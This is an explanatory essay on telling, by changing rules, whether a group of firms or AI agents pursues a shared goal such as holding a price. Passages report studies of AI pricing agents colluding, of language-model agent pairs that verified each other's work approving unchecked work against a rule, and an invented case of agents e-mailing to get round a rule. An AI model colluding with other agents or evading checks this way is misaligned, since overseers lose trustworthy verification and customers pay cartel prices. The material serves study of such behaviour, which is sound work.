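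In the two-firm market, each unit costs 10 to produce and sells for 100 minus total output. If the firms maximise their joint profit, they choose the total output Q that maximises (90 − Q) × Q. This is 45 units, which sell at 55 and earn the pair 2,025, compared with 1,800 for two independent firms. With a tax of 12 per unit, the pair maximises (78 − Q) × Q, so it cuts output to 39 and the price rises by 6 to 61. With independent firms, the price would rise by 8.

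Now suppose the pair aims to keep the price at 55 regardless of what it earns. Under the tax it still sells 45 units at 55 and earns 1,485, although it could earn 1,521 by letting the price rise to 61.

So the joint-profit pair has a collective goal, but its price moves in the same direction as the price of independent firms and almost as far. The sizes of the two rises follow from a formula in RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading. *Pass-through* is the change in price divided by the change in cost when the cost changes for every firm in a market:

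pass-through = 1 / (1 + conduct × (1 + curvature))

Conduct is 1 for a monopoly, and also for a pair that maximises joint profit, because the pair sets the monopoly price. For identical independent firms in a Cournot market, conduct is 1 divided by the number of firms. Curvature describes how the slope of the demand curve changes, and is zero for a straight line. The joint-profit pair therefore passes on 1/2 of the tax, or 6, and two independent firms pass on 2/3, or 8.

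An observer can identify the kind of group from the size of the price rise only if they know the shape of demand. Curvature is negative if the demand curve gets steeper as output falls. With a curvature of −0.5, the joint-profit pair would also pass on 2/3 of the tax, raising its price by 8. RBB Economics found little research measuring the curvature of demand in real markets.

The tax also doesn't distinguish a pair of programs that is holding a price from a pair that isn't responding to anything. If two programs make 22.5 units each whatever the tax, their price stays at 55 too. To tell the two pairs apart, the experimenter needs a rule that makes the old output levels impossible.

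### When the firms have to overproduce

Suppose the regulator, instead of imposing a tax, requires each firm to make exactly 30 units per round. The firms may destroy stock at no cost before it reaches the market. The pair now spends 600 on production whatever it does, so its profit depends only on revenue.

Independent firms each sell all 30 of their units, whatever the other does, and the price is 40. If one firm sells s units, the other's revenue keeps rising until it sells (100 − s)/2, which is at least 35 because s can't be more than 30. This assumes that the firms consider one round at a time; firms that expected retaliation for selling too much might destroy stock as well.

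A joint-profit pair sells the quantity S that maximises (100 − S) × S, which is 50. It destroys the other 10 units and charges 50, which brings in 2,500, compared with 2,400 if it sold everything. A pair with a price target of 55 can sell only 45 units, so it destroys 15. The two programs that act out of habit make the extra units because the rule requires it, and sell them all.

| What guides the two firms | Price before | Price under the tax | Price under the output rule | Units destroyed |
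|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own profit | 40 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| Joint profit | 55 | 61 | 50 | 10 |
| A price of 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| Habit | 55 | 55 | 40 | 0 |

The joint-profit pair has found a new way to pursue the same goal, but its price has fallen from 55 to 50. Before the rule, each unit the pair held back also saved the 10 it would have cost to make. Now the pair has already paid for the unit, so holding it back saves nothing, and the pair does better by selling 5 more units.

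A group's *goal variable*, the quantity it maximises or tries to hold at a target, stays the same across these experiments, but its level may change. For the joint-profit pair, the goal variable is profit, and the price is a means to it. The pair's profit falls from 2,025 to 1,521 under the tax and to 1,900 under the output rule, but in each case it is the most that the pair can earn. Only a group with a fixed target should keep the same level, and only while it can still reach the target.

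Adam Smith wrote in *Of Colonies*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that he had heard Dutch merchants in the spice islands burned whatever a good season produced beyond what they expected to sell in Europe "with such a profit as they think sufficient". On islands where they had no settlements, they paid people to gather the young blossoms and leaves of clove and nutmeg trees. If these reports were right, the goal variable was profit, and burning spices and stripping trees were means to it.

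In Smith's account of the English East India Company, local chiefs sometimes ordered a peasant to plough up a field of poppies and sow grain, so that they could sell the opium they already had at a better price. At other times, when they expected an extraordinary profit from opium, they had fields of grain ploughed up to make room for poppies. The pursuit of profit explains both orders, but someone who recorded only the area under poppies would have seen it rise and fall with no sign of a goal. Smith also predicted that if an order from Europe stopped the company's servants from openly setting up monopolies for their private trade, they would do so secretly and indirectly.

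### How many rule changes are enough

Before any rule changes, a price of 55 is consistent with a goal of joint profit, a target price, or no goal at all. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, face the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues note that any behaviour is consistent with zero reward for every action, since the agent would then have no reason to prefer one action over another.

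Changing the environment narrows the possible explanations for an agent's behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies an experimenter who chooses a series of environments and observes the agent's best policy in each. Every observation rules out the goals under which another policy would have been better. Similarly, if the price stays at 55 after the tax, that rules out joint profit as the goal, and the output rule then distinguishes a price target from habit.

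Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments are enough to identify the goal of an agent whose choices are partly random, provided the environments differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives conditions for identifying a goal that several agents share when their actions have different effects. According to the paper, a single agent would work just as well if it kept the same goal and adapted as its environment changed, which is the situation a rule change creates.

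These results rely on idealised agents. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and if the agent pursues its goal perfectly even in unfamiliar conditions. Real AI systems make mistakes. For example, a pair pursuing joint profit might misjudge demand and destroy 13 units instead of 10, which would make it look as if they were pursuing a price target.

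The environments also have to differ in ways that distinguish the possible goals. Suppose a pair aims to sell exactly 45 units. Under both the tax and the output rule, it behaves just like a pair with a price target of 55, because 45 units always sell at 55 while demand stays the same. The two pairs would behave differently if demand shifted so that the price became 120 minus the number of units sold, and neither the tax nor the output rule applied. The pair with the price target would then sell 65 units at 55, while the pair with the sales target would sell 45 units at 75.

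## Choosing a rule change that separates the two predictions

The tester couldn't use the tax on the two-firm market to distinguish a pair holding its price at 55 from a pair acting out of habit, but could do so by requiring each firm to make 30 units. The result therefore depends on which rule the tester changes. The tester should make most of the other choices, such as the group's boundary and the length of the test, before changing the rule.

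### Naming the goal and computing both predictions

The tester first writes down the outcome to measure and the goal the group supposedly pursues. These may be different variables, such as price and joint profit. The description of the goal should be precise enough that a result could show it to be wrong. "The firms want a high price" would fit a final price of 45, 50 or 55, but "the firms will keep the price between 54 and 56 by whatever means they can find" would fit only 55.

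The next step is to predict where the outcome would settle under the new rule if nothing pursued the goal, and where it would settle if the group did. If the two predictions are the same, the rule change is useless for the test, however drastic it is.

Economists face this problem when they try to infer from prices whether firms compete or collude. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) shows that an outside change can expose a wrong model of the firms only if that model and the true one predict different responses to it. In one of the paper's examples, each firm charges the same price in many towns. A rise in a rival's costs in one town hardly affects that price, whether the firms compete or act as a monopoly, so it can't show which they are doing. When Duarte and colleagues tested models of the yogurt market, some commonly used sources of variation had almost no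 power to tell the models apart.

According to *Learning Firm Conduct* (Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2024), a change is informative when the rival models predict that firms will pass on different amounts of a cost increase to customers. Under the tax on the two-firm market, a tester who didn't know the firms' costs would have to tell a price rise of 8 from a rise of 6. The output rule separates independent firms from a joint-profit pair better, because it lowers the pair's price by 5 and doesn't lower the independent firms' price.

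Neither prediction is likely to be exactly right, and Duarte and colleagues compare two ways of dealing with this. A researcher can test each model separately, but with enough data this rejects every model that is even slightly wrong. Or the researcher can ask which of two models fits better, which often still favours the one nearer the truth. They liken the separate tests to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the comparison to a preponderance of the evidence. So if the two models predict 40 and 50 and the tester observes a steady 49, the tester should favour the model that predicted 50.

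### Four requirements for the rule

The new rule should block the means the group now uses to reach the outcome. If it only penalizes those means, the group may accept the penalty and keep using them, as the pair with a price target did under the tax.

The rule should also leave open another route to the suspected collective goal. Under the output rule, the firms could still destroy stock. If the regulator had banned that too, every pair would have sold 60 units at 40, whatever its goal. The tester needs to know at least one open route and be able to see whether the group takes it, for example from a record of stock or of the agents' messages.

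The rule change must shift the predicted equilibrium by an amount that is large compared with the ordinary variation in the outcome. If the price already varies by 3 from round to round, a predicted fall from 55 to 40 will be easy to see, but a fall to 53 will not.

Finally, the participants must be able to notice the rule. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, subtracted expected damages from the profits of AI agents that charged high prices. The agents saw their reduced profits but not the rule that reduced them, and a keyword search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. Such agents can learn that high prices pay less, but they can hardly look for a way round a rule they don't know exists.

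### A control group and a fresh group

If the price falls after a rule change, the cause may be something else, such as a drop in demand. The tester therefore needs a control group that continues under the old rule. A new group that starts under the new rule is also useful, because it shows where the outcome settles without the old group's history.

Both are easier to arrange with AI agents than with firms, because an experimenter can save a group's history and resume from it several times. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, did this with pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work. A rule let agents accept their partner's work only based on the complete log, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send, and a reward still favoured accepting. Once both agents in a pair had accepted in two episodes, Cahyono saved their history and resumed from it under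 different conditions.

With the model GPT-6-Luna, the pairs accepted each other's work in 83 per cent of episodes when the reward continued and in 78 per cent when it stopped without notice. When Cahyono also wiped both agents' memories, they never accepted it. The new rule therefore didn't lead to acceptance by itself, so the pairs that kept their memories must have been acting on something they remembered. The result also depended on whether the agents knew about the change. In a small pilot on database searches, pairs broke the rule in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they received notice of the change.

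A fresh group is informative only if it settles at the equilibrium when left alone. Cahyono tried the same design in two markets and got no usable result from either. In one, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93, but fresh agents opened above both, near the price ceiling in their instructions. In the other, an auction, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and copied the last price. Each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so none could gain by undercutting the others, and nothing pulled the price back to the competitive level.

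### Fines, damages and neutral rule changes

A *neutral rule change* does not change the equilibrium outcome, so if the outcome persists, we learn nothing about goals. The flat fee on the two firms was neutral up to 900, and a fine for price-fixing can also be neutral.

Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, models a cartel that sets its price each period while trying not to arouse suspicion. The chance of detection depends on how sharply the price changes. If the authorities detect the cartel, each firm pays a fixed fine and also damages, which build up while the firm overcharges. The cartel raises its price gradually until it reaches a steady level, P*. At that level, a slightly higher price would add as much to expected damages as to profit:

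π′(P*) = κ × x′(P*)

Here π′ is the extra profit from a slightly higher price and x′ is the extra damages. The factor κ (kappa) is the expected cost today of one more dollar of damages. It is higher if detection is more likely, if courts multiply the damages, or if evidence of past overcharging lasts longer.

The fine doesn't appear in this equation because the cartel can't reduce its expected fine by charging a little less. The fine is the same at every price, and a tiny change in a steady price has practically no effect on the chance of detection.

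Suppose the two firms form a cartel and charge 55. Each round, they have a 5 per cent chance of being caught and fined 1,000 each. The expected fine is about 50 per firm each round, but a firm earns 1,012.50 a round in the cartel and 900 outside it, so the cartel is still worthwhile and its price stays at 55. A fine of 3,000 would cost each firm about 150 a round in expectation, more than the 112.50 it gains from the cartel, so the firms would do better not to form one.

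The next rule change replaces the fine with damages equal to the overcharge, which is the price minus the competitive price of 40, multiplied by the number of units sold. Suppose each dollar of damages costs the firms 25 cents in expectation. This can be more than the 5 cents implied by the 5 per cent chance of detection in one round because the firms remain liable for earlier overcharges. The cartel then maximises (P − 10)(100 − P) − 0.25 × (P − 40)(100 − P) by setting the price P at 50.

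Even damages can leave the best price unchanged. If a court measured the overcharge as the price minus the firms' unit cost of 10, the damages would be proportional to profit. The firms would expect to keep 75 per cent of their profit at any price, so 55 would still be the best price. Harrington shows more generally that when damages depend on the amount sold, a lower benchmark price leads the cartel to charge more.

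The result for fines depends on how detection works. If a high price also arouses suspicion, a fine lowers the steady price, though only slightly if the price level has little effect on detection. Harrington notes in a companion paper that the result also assumes no firm is tempted to undercut the agreed price. When no firm is tempted, the cartel's price is an equilibrium as well as the result of a joint goal, so both explanations predict 55 after a fixed fine. A cartel that stays at 55 has not needed a counter-move. A fall to 50 under damages does not show that the firms have abandoned their goal, since 50 is now the price that earns them most.

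### Powers's test for a controlled variable

In William Powers's *perceptual control theory*, people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to an internally set value. An observer can't see that value directly but can look for the variable that the behaviour keeps steady. In *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) suggested guessing at a variable, disturbing it in as many ways as possible without overwhelming the system, and checking whether the variable stays nearly constant.

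Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, demonstrated the method with a control stick and four bars of light on a screen. A computer pushed each bar up and down at random. The stick moved all four bars by the same amount, two in one direction and two in the other. Each subject chose one bar and held it steady.

Powers calculated how much each bar would have varied if the subject's movements had been unrelated to the disturbances. Over long runs, the other three bars varied about as much as expected. The chosen bar varied far less, because the subject's movements cancelled the disturbances to it. As a check, Powers covered the chosen bar with cardboard, and the subject lost control of it, while covering the others made no difference.

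Subjects could also control a relationship between bars, for example by keeping two level with each other while both drifted up and down. An observer who tested each bar separately would have missed this. Similarly, a group of pricing programs might hold the average price in a town steady while every individual price moved.

The random pushes are state perturbations, which an equilibrium can also cancel, as the two independent firms did after the forced cut in output. Powers's test can identify a protected variable, but finding out whether it stays protected when the usual means of protecting it are removed requires a rule change.

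Powers also changed the link between the stick and the bar. When the change was mild, most subjects noticed nothing and held the bar as steady as before. In a more extreme version, the stick worked backwards near the centre of the screen. A few subjects complained that it was broken, but they soon did as well as the rest by jumping quickly across the backward region. A computer simulation of a simple control system did the same, so this recovery didn't require a new method. This is a reason to choose a rule change that completely blocks the group's current means instead of just distorting them. Powers and colleagues attributed new methods to a separate process of reorganisation, in which a system tries new internal connections until one reduces its errors.

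### The retained share

After the rule change, the tester needs to measure how much of the old outcome has survived. The *retained share* compares the outcome before and after with the equilibrium prediction for the new rule:

retained share = (outcome after − equilibrium prediction) / (outcome before − equilibrium prediction)

The share is 0 if the outcome has moved all the way to the equilibrium prediction and 1 if it hasn't moved. Under the output rule, the joint-profit pair's price falls from 55 to 50, while the equilibrium prediction is 40. The pair's retained share is (50 − 40)/(55 − 40) = 0.67.

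Garra's collusion index is similar to the retained share, but uses the monopoly price in place of the earlier price. It therefore measures how close the agents come to monopoly rather than how much of their earlier outcome they keep.

The share can't be interpreted without the means, so the table gives both for three pairs that start at 55. The equilibrium predictions are 48 under the tax and 40 under the output rule.

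| What guides the pair | Share under the tax | What the pair does | Share under the output rule | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 1.86 | Makes 39 units instead of 45 | 0.67 | Destroys 10 units |
| A price of 55 | 1 | Makes 45 units as before | 1 | Destroys 15 units |
| Habit | 1 | Makes 45 units as before | 0 | Sells everything |

Under the tax, the pair with a price target and the pair with a habit have the same share and act the same way. A high share achieved by the old means may come from a goal, habit, slow adjustment, hysteresis or a rule that nobody noticed. Cahyono's agents kept accepting unverified work as before and made no counter-move. Under the output rule, the pair with the price target destroys stock for the first time, which habit can't explain.

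The share can also be low when a pair is making a counter-move. If the pair with the price target could dispose of only 2 units a round, the price would be 42 and the share 0.13, even though the pair did all it could to return the price to 55. The joint-profit pair's share of 1.86 under the tax has a different cause. Its most profitable price rises from 55 to 61, further from the equilibrium prediction.

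An error in the equilibrium prediction distorts the share more when the predicted move is small. Suppose no group is pursuing the price, so the share should be 0. If the price falls from 55 to 40 and the tester predicted 39, the share comes out at 0.06. If the price falls from 55 to 53 and the tester predicted 52, the same error of 1 produces a share of 0.33.

The prediction must also be calculated for the new rule. When Garra added a seller that charged random prices to a market with two AI agents, the equilibrium price for the agents fell from about 1.47 to 1.38. A price of 1.42 would therefore be below the old equilibrium but above the new one.

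A wrong assumption about the firms can distort the result more than a small numerical error. The prediction of 40 under the output rule assumes that each firm looks only one round ahead. Suppose instead that each firm destroys 5 of its 30 units, which keeps the price at 50, and expects the other firm to stop destroying stock permanently if it ever sells all 30 of its own units. A firm that sells all 30 earns 1,350 in that round instead of 1,250, but only 1,200 in every later round. If it cares enough about later rounds, it will keep destroying stock for its own benefit. A price of 50 is then an equilibrium, and the retained share is 0 instead of 0.67.

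The firms destroy stock under both explanations, so the record of the means they used can't distinguish between the two. The tester could make one firm sell all 30 units for a round and watch the other. If the other firm carries on destroying stock, fear of retaliation probably isn't what keeps the price up. If it retaliates, both explanations remain possible, and the tester needs a rule that makes retaliation impossible.

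### Can a test establish a goal at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such a measurement shows how well a system fits the model chosen to describe it. They start with a mouse that may be looking for cheese. Without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns, every route reaches it equally well.

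Ordinary cheese also makes the mouse's behavior hard to predict, because the mouse might want that particular piece, any piece, or just relief from hunger, and it might not go for cheese that it could eat only later. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on the other's. The observer then has to use game theory and assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

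A tester who computes both predictions in advance would reject the missing-cheese and black-hole set-ups before running them, because in each one the outcome is the same whatever the mouse does.

Naming the goal in advance only partly settles what exactly the mouse wants. It stops the tester from choosing whichever description turns out to fit, but other descriptions may fit equally well, as a sales target of 45 units and a price target of 55 did. Further rule changes can eliminate some of the alternatives, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

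The two mice illustrate the hardest problem for a test of groups, which is that naming a goal doesn't establish that the group is an agent. The tester doesn't have to assume either cooperation or competition, but can make a prediction for each and compare them with what happens. However, the tester can only choose among the models they have thought of, and the comparison that Duarte and colleagues recommend will select the better of two models even when both are wrong.

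Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings. A tester meets the first condition by publishing the goal, the boundary of the group and both predictions beforehand. The tester can then draw a limited conclusion, such as "these firms behaved more like a pair holding a price of 55 than like two firms each seeking its own profit". A regulator can use that conclusion to judge whether the firms will look for another way to hold the price when it bans the destruction of stock, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the pair really has a goal.

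## Detecting moves made before a rule takes effect

Regulators often announce a rule weeks or months before they enforce it. Until enforcement begins, the old incentives still apply, so a system that reacts only to past events will carry on as before. If a group of pricing programs uses this time to set up another way of holding its price, something in the group must be acting on a forecast. Such a response is an *anticipatory counter-move*, a counter-move that begins after the group learns of or foresees a rule but before the rule takes effect.

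### Correcting an error and forecasting one

A restoring response begins with an error, such as a vending machine charging $2.50 when the others charge $3. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases its account of purpose on errors of this kind. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used *negative feedback* to mean that the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does. They thought that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time.

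Some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail makes no such prediction, because it can judge from the strength of a scent how far away the source is but not where the source is heading. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what the paper calls second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

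The interest in prediction came from the war. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach a plane, so the device had to forecast where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

Engineers use a related method called *feedforward control*. The teaching slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* illustrate it with a boiler drum, which loses water as steam. A feedback controller measures the water level and adjusts the supply only after the level has changed. The drum holds little water, so a sudden demand for steam changes the level quickly. A feedforward controller measures the flow of steam and adjusts the water supply before the level changes. It needs a model of how steam and water affect the level. No model is perfect, so engineers normally add feedback to correct the remaining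 error.

Feedforward control can still be too slow. If extra water takes longer to affect the level than extra steam does, a perfect controller would have to act before it could measure any change in the steam. An announcement can solve this problem for a group of pricing programs. If the programs need six weeks to set up a new way of coordinating, they can keep the price at $3 without interruption only if they receive the announcement at least six weeks before the rule takes effect.

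### Separating the announcement from the rule

To measure the effect of announcing a rule, the tester needs to announce it to some groups but not others, and to enforce it on only half of the groups in each set. With AI agents, the tester can start the groups in all four conditions from copies of the same saved history.

| | Rule takes effect in week 20 | Rule never takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice in week 10** | Announced and enforced | Announced, then withdrawn at the end of week 19 |
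| **No notice** | Enforced without notice | Neither announced nor enforced |

In weeks 10 to 19, all four groups still operate under the old rule, so any systematic difference between the groups with notice and those without must come from expecting the new rule.

From week 20, we can measure the rule's effect on an unprepared group by comparing the group that faces the rule without notice with the group that has neither rule nor notice. Comparing the two groups under the rule then shows the effect of notice. If the group with notice prepared before the rule took effect, its price should fall less than the other group's, or not at all.

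The remaining comparison is between withdrawing the announcement and never making one. If a group was preparing a new method only to get around the rule, it has no reason to continue once the rule is withdrawn. If it continues, it may have another use for the method.

The tester should choose at random which announcements to withdraw, because otherwise a withdrawal might be a response to something the group did. The group must also believe the announcement, so the tester should use a fresh copy of the group each time instead of giving the same group repeated false alarms.

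Governments can rarely run such an experiment, but researchers can learn something from the dates on which a reform was announced and introduced. *Anatomy of Welfare Reform Evaluation* (Blundell, Francesconi and van der Klaauw, 2011) used these dates to study a British reform of benefits for people in work. It found that the announcement had important effects on single mothers' employment, and that evaluations ignoring these effects underestimated the reform's impact by 15 to 35 per cent. If some mothers find jobs between the announcement and the reform, a comparison that starts just before the reform misses them. For the same reason, a tester should measure the "before" outcome in the retained share before week 10, not in week 19.

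### An invented timeline

Suppose the vending machines in three towns all charge $3 for water. In week 10 the marketplace announces that from week 20 the machines will no longer see one another's prices. The one-shot equilibrium price is still $2. The first town's programs are learners, which charge $3 only because the other machines match any cut. The other two towns have keepers, which can hold the price at $3 by e-mailing their prices to one another. One town has late keepers, which respond only when the price falls, and the other has early keepers, which act on the announcement. The figures in the table are invented.

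| Week | Learners' price | Late keepers' price | Late keepers' e-mails per week | Early keepers' price | Early keepers' e-mails per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 0 | $3.00 | 0 |
| 12 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 0 | $3.00 | 4 |
| 19 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 0 | $3.00 | 15 |
| 20 | $2.80 | $2.80 | 0 | $3.00 | 15 |
| 22 | $2.40 | $2.50 | 6 | $3.00 | 15 |
| 26 | $2.00 | $2.90 | 15 | $3.00 | 15 |
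| 30 | $2.00 | $3.00 | 15 | $3.00 | 15 |

The learners relocate to $2. The late keepers' price dips and then recovers as they find the new method. In week 22 the two towns are hard to tell apart by price, with retained shares of 0.4 and 0.5, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that both were relocating.

The early keepers' price never changes, so a tester looking only at prices couldn't tell their town from one where the rule was neutral or where no program noticed it. The tester could tell from the e-mails, but only by recording them since before the announcement. A tester who started in week 19 would find 15 e-mails a week both before and after the rule took effect, and might take them for an old habit.

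The other arms of the experiment would help confirm what the e-mails were for. If the marketplace withdrew the rule at the end of week 19, the early keepers could stop e-mailing and still hold $3 by watching one another's prices. If it imposed the rule without notice, the early keepers' price would dip and recover like the late keepers'.

### Individuals foresee rules too

The most serious objection to using timing as evidence is that each member of a group can read an announcement and prepare for its own benefit, so a response before week 20 doesn't show that the group has a goal.

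Economists have long had to allow for such foresight. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a statistical model fitted under one policy can't reliably predict what will happen under another. The model describes decisions people made based on their expectations at the time, and a new policy changes those expectations. This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had estimated its effect as if firms believed every change in the credit was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Firms that know this buy more equipment while the credit lasts. When it is absent they hold back, because its return would reduce the value of equipment they already own. This can happen without any firm caring about total investment. With the figures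 Lucas used for depreciation and the cost of capital, switching on the temporary credit raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would.

The prediction for an equilibrium should therefore account for what the members can foresee. Suppose the learners could reason about the coming rule. A program could cut its price on the last day of week 19 without being matched, because by the next morning the other machines would be unable to see the cut. If every program expects the others to cut that day, holding $3 the day before won't prevent it, so they might as well cut a day earlier too. Programs that reasoned far enough ahead could start cutting as soon as they read the announcement. Their price would move early towards $2, whereas the early keepers' price stays at $3.

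Lucas also warned that when a government changes policy without any announced pattern, people discover the change only gradually, and their responses are hard to predict. This applies to the groups in the experiment that get no notice of the rule. Their prices in the first weeks may reflect how fast the programs learn more than where the equilibrium lies.

Japanese households bought goods early before the consumption tax rose from 3 to 5 per cent on 1 April 1997, after months of heavy newspaper coverage. *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase* (Cashin, 2017) reports that spending on durable goods such as furniture was 8 per cent above its expected level two months before the rise and 23 per cent above in the final month. Spending on goods that keep well, such as toilet paper, was 9 per cent higher than expected in the final month, but spending on perishables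 and other things that households can't store was only 1.5 per cent higher. Spending on durable and storable goods fell sharply when the tax went up and returned to its previous trend within a few months. British vapers also stocked up before a new duty (Retail Times, *Vapers rushed to stockpile ahead of new vape tax*, 2026).

Cashin found that households mainly changed when they bought things and hardly changed how much they consumed. A household that stocks up on toilet paper in March is pursuing its own goal by preparing another way to get its usual supply. But no household was trying to produce a national surge in March or a slump in April.

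Britain's ban on disposable vapes is a harder case, because the national total stayed nearly level while people changed their methods. The government announced the ban in January 2024 and it took effect in June 2025. ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026) gives results from surveys carried out each spring:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
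| Adults who vape | 10.7% | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| Vapers who mainly use pod devices | 15% | 25% | 42% |

The shift to pods, which vapers can reuse, had begun before the ban took effect. Brands that were popular for their disposables had brought out pod versions. If a tester had named "about 10 per cent of adults vape" as the outcome, this early shift would look like an anticipatory counter-move. But it's hard to see who would have had that aim. Each manufacturer could protect its own sales by launching a pod, whatever the others did, and each vaper could buy one.

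The steady total also hides a lot of movement. Among people who had mainly used disposables just before the ban, 30 per cent told ASH that they had stopped vaping in the three months after it. Other people must have taken up vaping for the total to stay level. The share of adults who vape had risen from 9.1 to 10.7 per cent in the year to spring 2024, so it might have kept rising without the announcement. Nobody can check this, because there is no comparable population for which no ban was announced.

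So early movement alone isn't enough evidence of pursuit. A tester should look for early preparation of another route to the same outcome, through activity that would be pointless if the rule weren't coming. The early keepers' e-mails in weeks 10 to 19 fit this description, since the machines could still see one another's prices. But the timing shows only that the rule was foreseen, not whether the group foresaw it or its members did so separately.

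### Pursuing a goal without anticipating

A group can pursue a goal without preparing for anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a bloodhound following a scent as purposeful, although this involves no prediction. They noted that an animal or machine may be unable to predict because its senses don't supply the right information or because its internal organisation can't use that information. A group of AI systems could fail to anticipate a rule for either reason.

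Pricing programs that learn only from rewards usually have no way to take in an announcement. Suppose a program estimates that a machine earns $30 a day when it charges $3 and $20 a day when it charges $2. Each day, the program moves the estimate for the price it charged a tenth of the way towards that day's earnings. This is a simplified form of Q-learning. Once the marketplace hides the prices, other machines undercut this one, and charging $3 earns only $10 a day. The estimate for $3 falls to $28 after one day and $26.20 after two, and it takes seven days to drop below the $20 estimate for $2. The announcement in week 10 has no effect on the estimates, because it doesn't change what the machine earns.

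For such programs, the groups with and without notice should behave alike until week 20, so the tester can't infer anything about their goals from a lack of preparation. If they are pursuing a price of $3, they will have to find a new method by trial and error, so the price should dip and then recover. This pattern is weaker evidence than early preparation, because prices can also swing on their way to a new equilibrium, as they did in the two-firm market after the tax. The tester should check that the price stays up and that the programs are using a new method to hold it there.

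If the system being tested includes the programs' supplier, however, the supplier's staff can read the notice. If they retrain the programs in week 15, in a simulated market where the machines can't see one another's prices, the supplier has prepared for the new rule on the programs' behalf.

Language-model agents can read the notice, so their doing nothing before week 20 is stronger evidence. But they may have forgotten the notice by then or misjudged what the rule would do. They may also have had no reason to hurry, since an e-mail list that takes them an hour to set up can wait until the last day of week 19. The tester should therefore choose a counter-move that takes time to prepare and give the agents enough notice to complete it. Cahyono told some agents that their rewards would stop "from this episode on", so they had no time to prepare and the experiment couldn't show whether they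 would have acted in advance.

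## Deciding whether the group or its members made the counter-move

The early keepers' e-mails show that something in their town foresaw the rule, but each program might have started e-mailing for the sake of its own machine. Any counter-move raises the same doubt. When a city closes a bridge, each driver who must be at work by nine finds another way across the river, and about as many people as before arrive on time. A tester who had chosen the number of people arriving on time as the outcome would see it stay about the same by new means, although no driver was trying to preserve it.

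To tell whether the group or its members made a counter-move, the tester can first ask whether each member would have made the same move for its own benefit.

### A benchmark for each member

For each member, the tester works out the best response under the new rule, given the member's goal, its information and what the others are doing. The member's own goal explains its move if the move is that best response, but the tester needs another explanation if the move serves that goal less well.

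Under the output rule, each firm has to make 30 units a round but may destroy some of them, so only revenue matters. If both firms sell everything, the price is 40 and each earns 1,200. If only one firm destroys a unit, it sells 29 at a price of 41 and earns 1,189, which is 11 less, while the other firm earns 30 more. If each firm destroys five units, the price is 50 and each earns 1,250.

The table shows one firm's revenue in a single round.

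| | Other firm sells 30 | Other firm sells 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm sells 30** | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| **Firm sells 25** | 1,125 | 1,250 |

A firm earns more in that round by selling everything, whatever the other firm does. The benchmark is therefore to destroy nothing, and a firm that destroys five units earns 75 or 100 less than if it had sold them.

The benchmark would be different if the regulator required 60 units from each firm. Selling all 120 would push the price to zero, so each firm would have its own reason to destroy stock. Two firms acting separately would each sell about 33 units and destroy 27, and the price would be about 33. Two firms seeking the highest joint revenue would each sell 25 and destroy 35, and the price would be 50. Destroying stock would therefore not be evidence of a group goal, and the tester would have to look at how much the firms destroy.

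### Dark trading after the European caps

In a real case from the stock market, the members' own interests explain most of a counter-move. A *dark pool* is a trading venue that doesn't show orders to the market before they trade. Investors use dark pools for large orders because other traders who see such an order coming can move the price against the investor. From 12 March 2018, European Union rules suspended dark trading in a share for six months if dark trading had made up more than 8 per cent of all trading in that share over the previous year. If dark trading on a single venue had exceeded 4 per cent of the total, only that venue had to stop. Very large trades were exempt.

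Many traders moved to *periodic auctions*, which collect orders for around a tenth of a second and then match them at one price. Ordinary exchanges show how much traders want to buy and sell at each price. *Periodic auctions*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that the operator of a periodic auction has to disclose only the expected price and quantity.

*Banning Dark Pools* (Neumeier, Gozluklu and colleagues, 2021), a study for the FCA, compared British shares that came under the ban with shares that didn't. The table gives the proportion of trading at each kind of venue in the weeks around the start and end of the ban. The set of shares differs slightly between the two dates.

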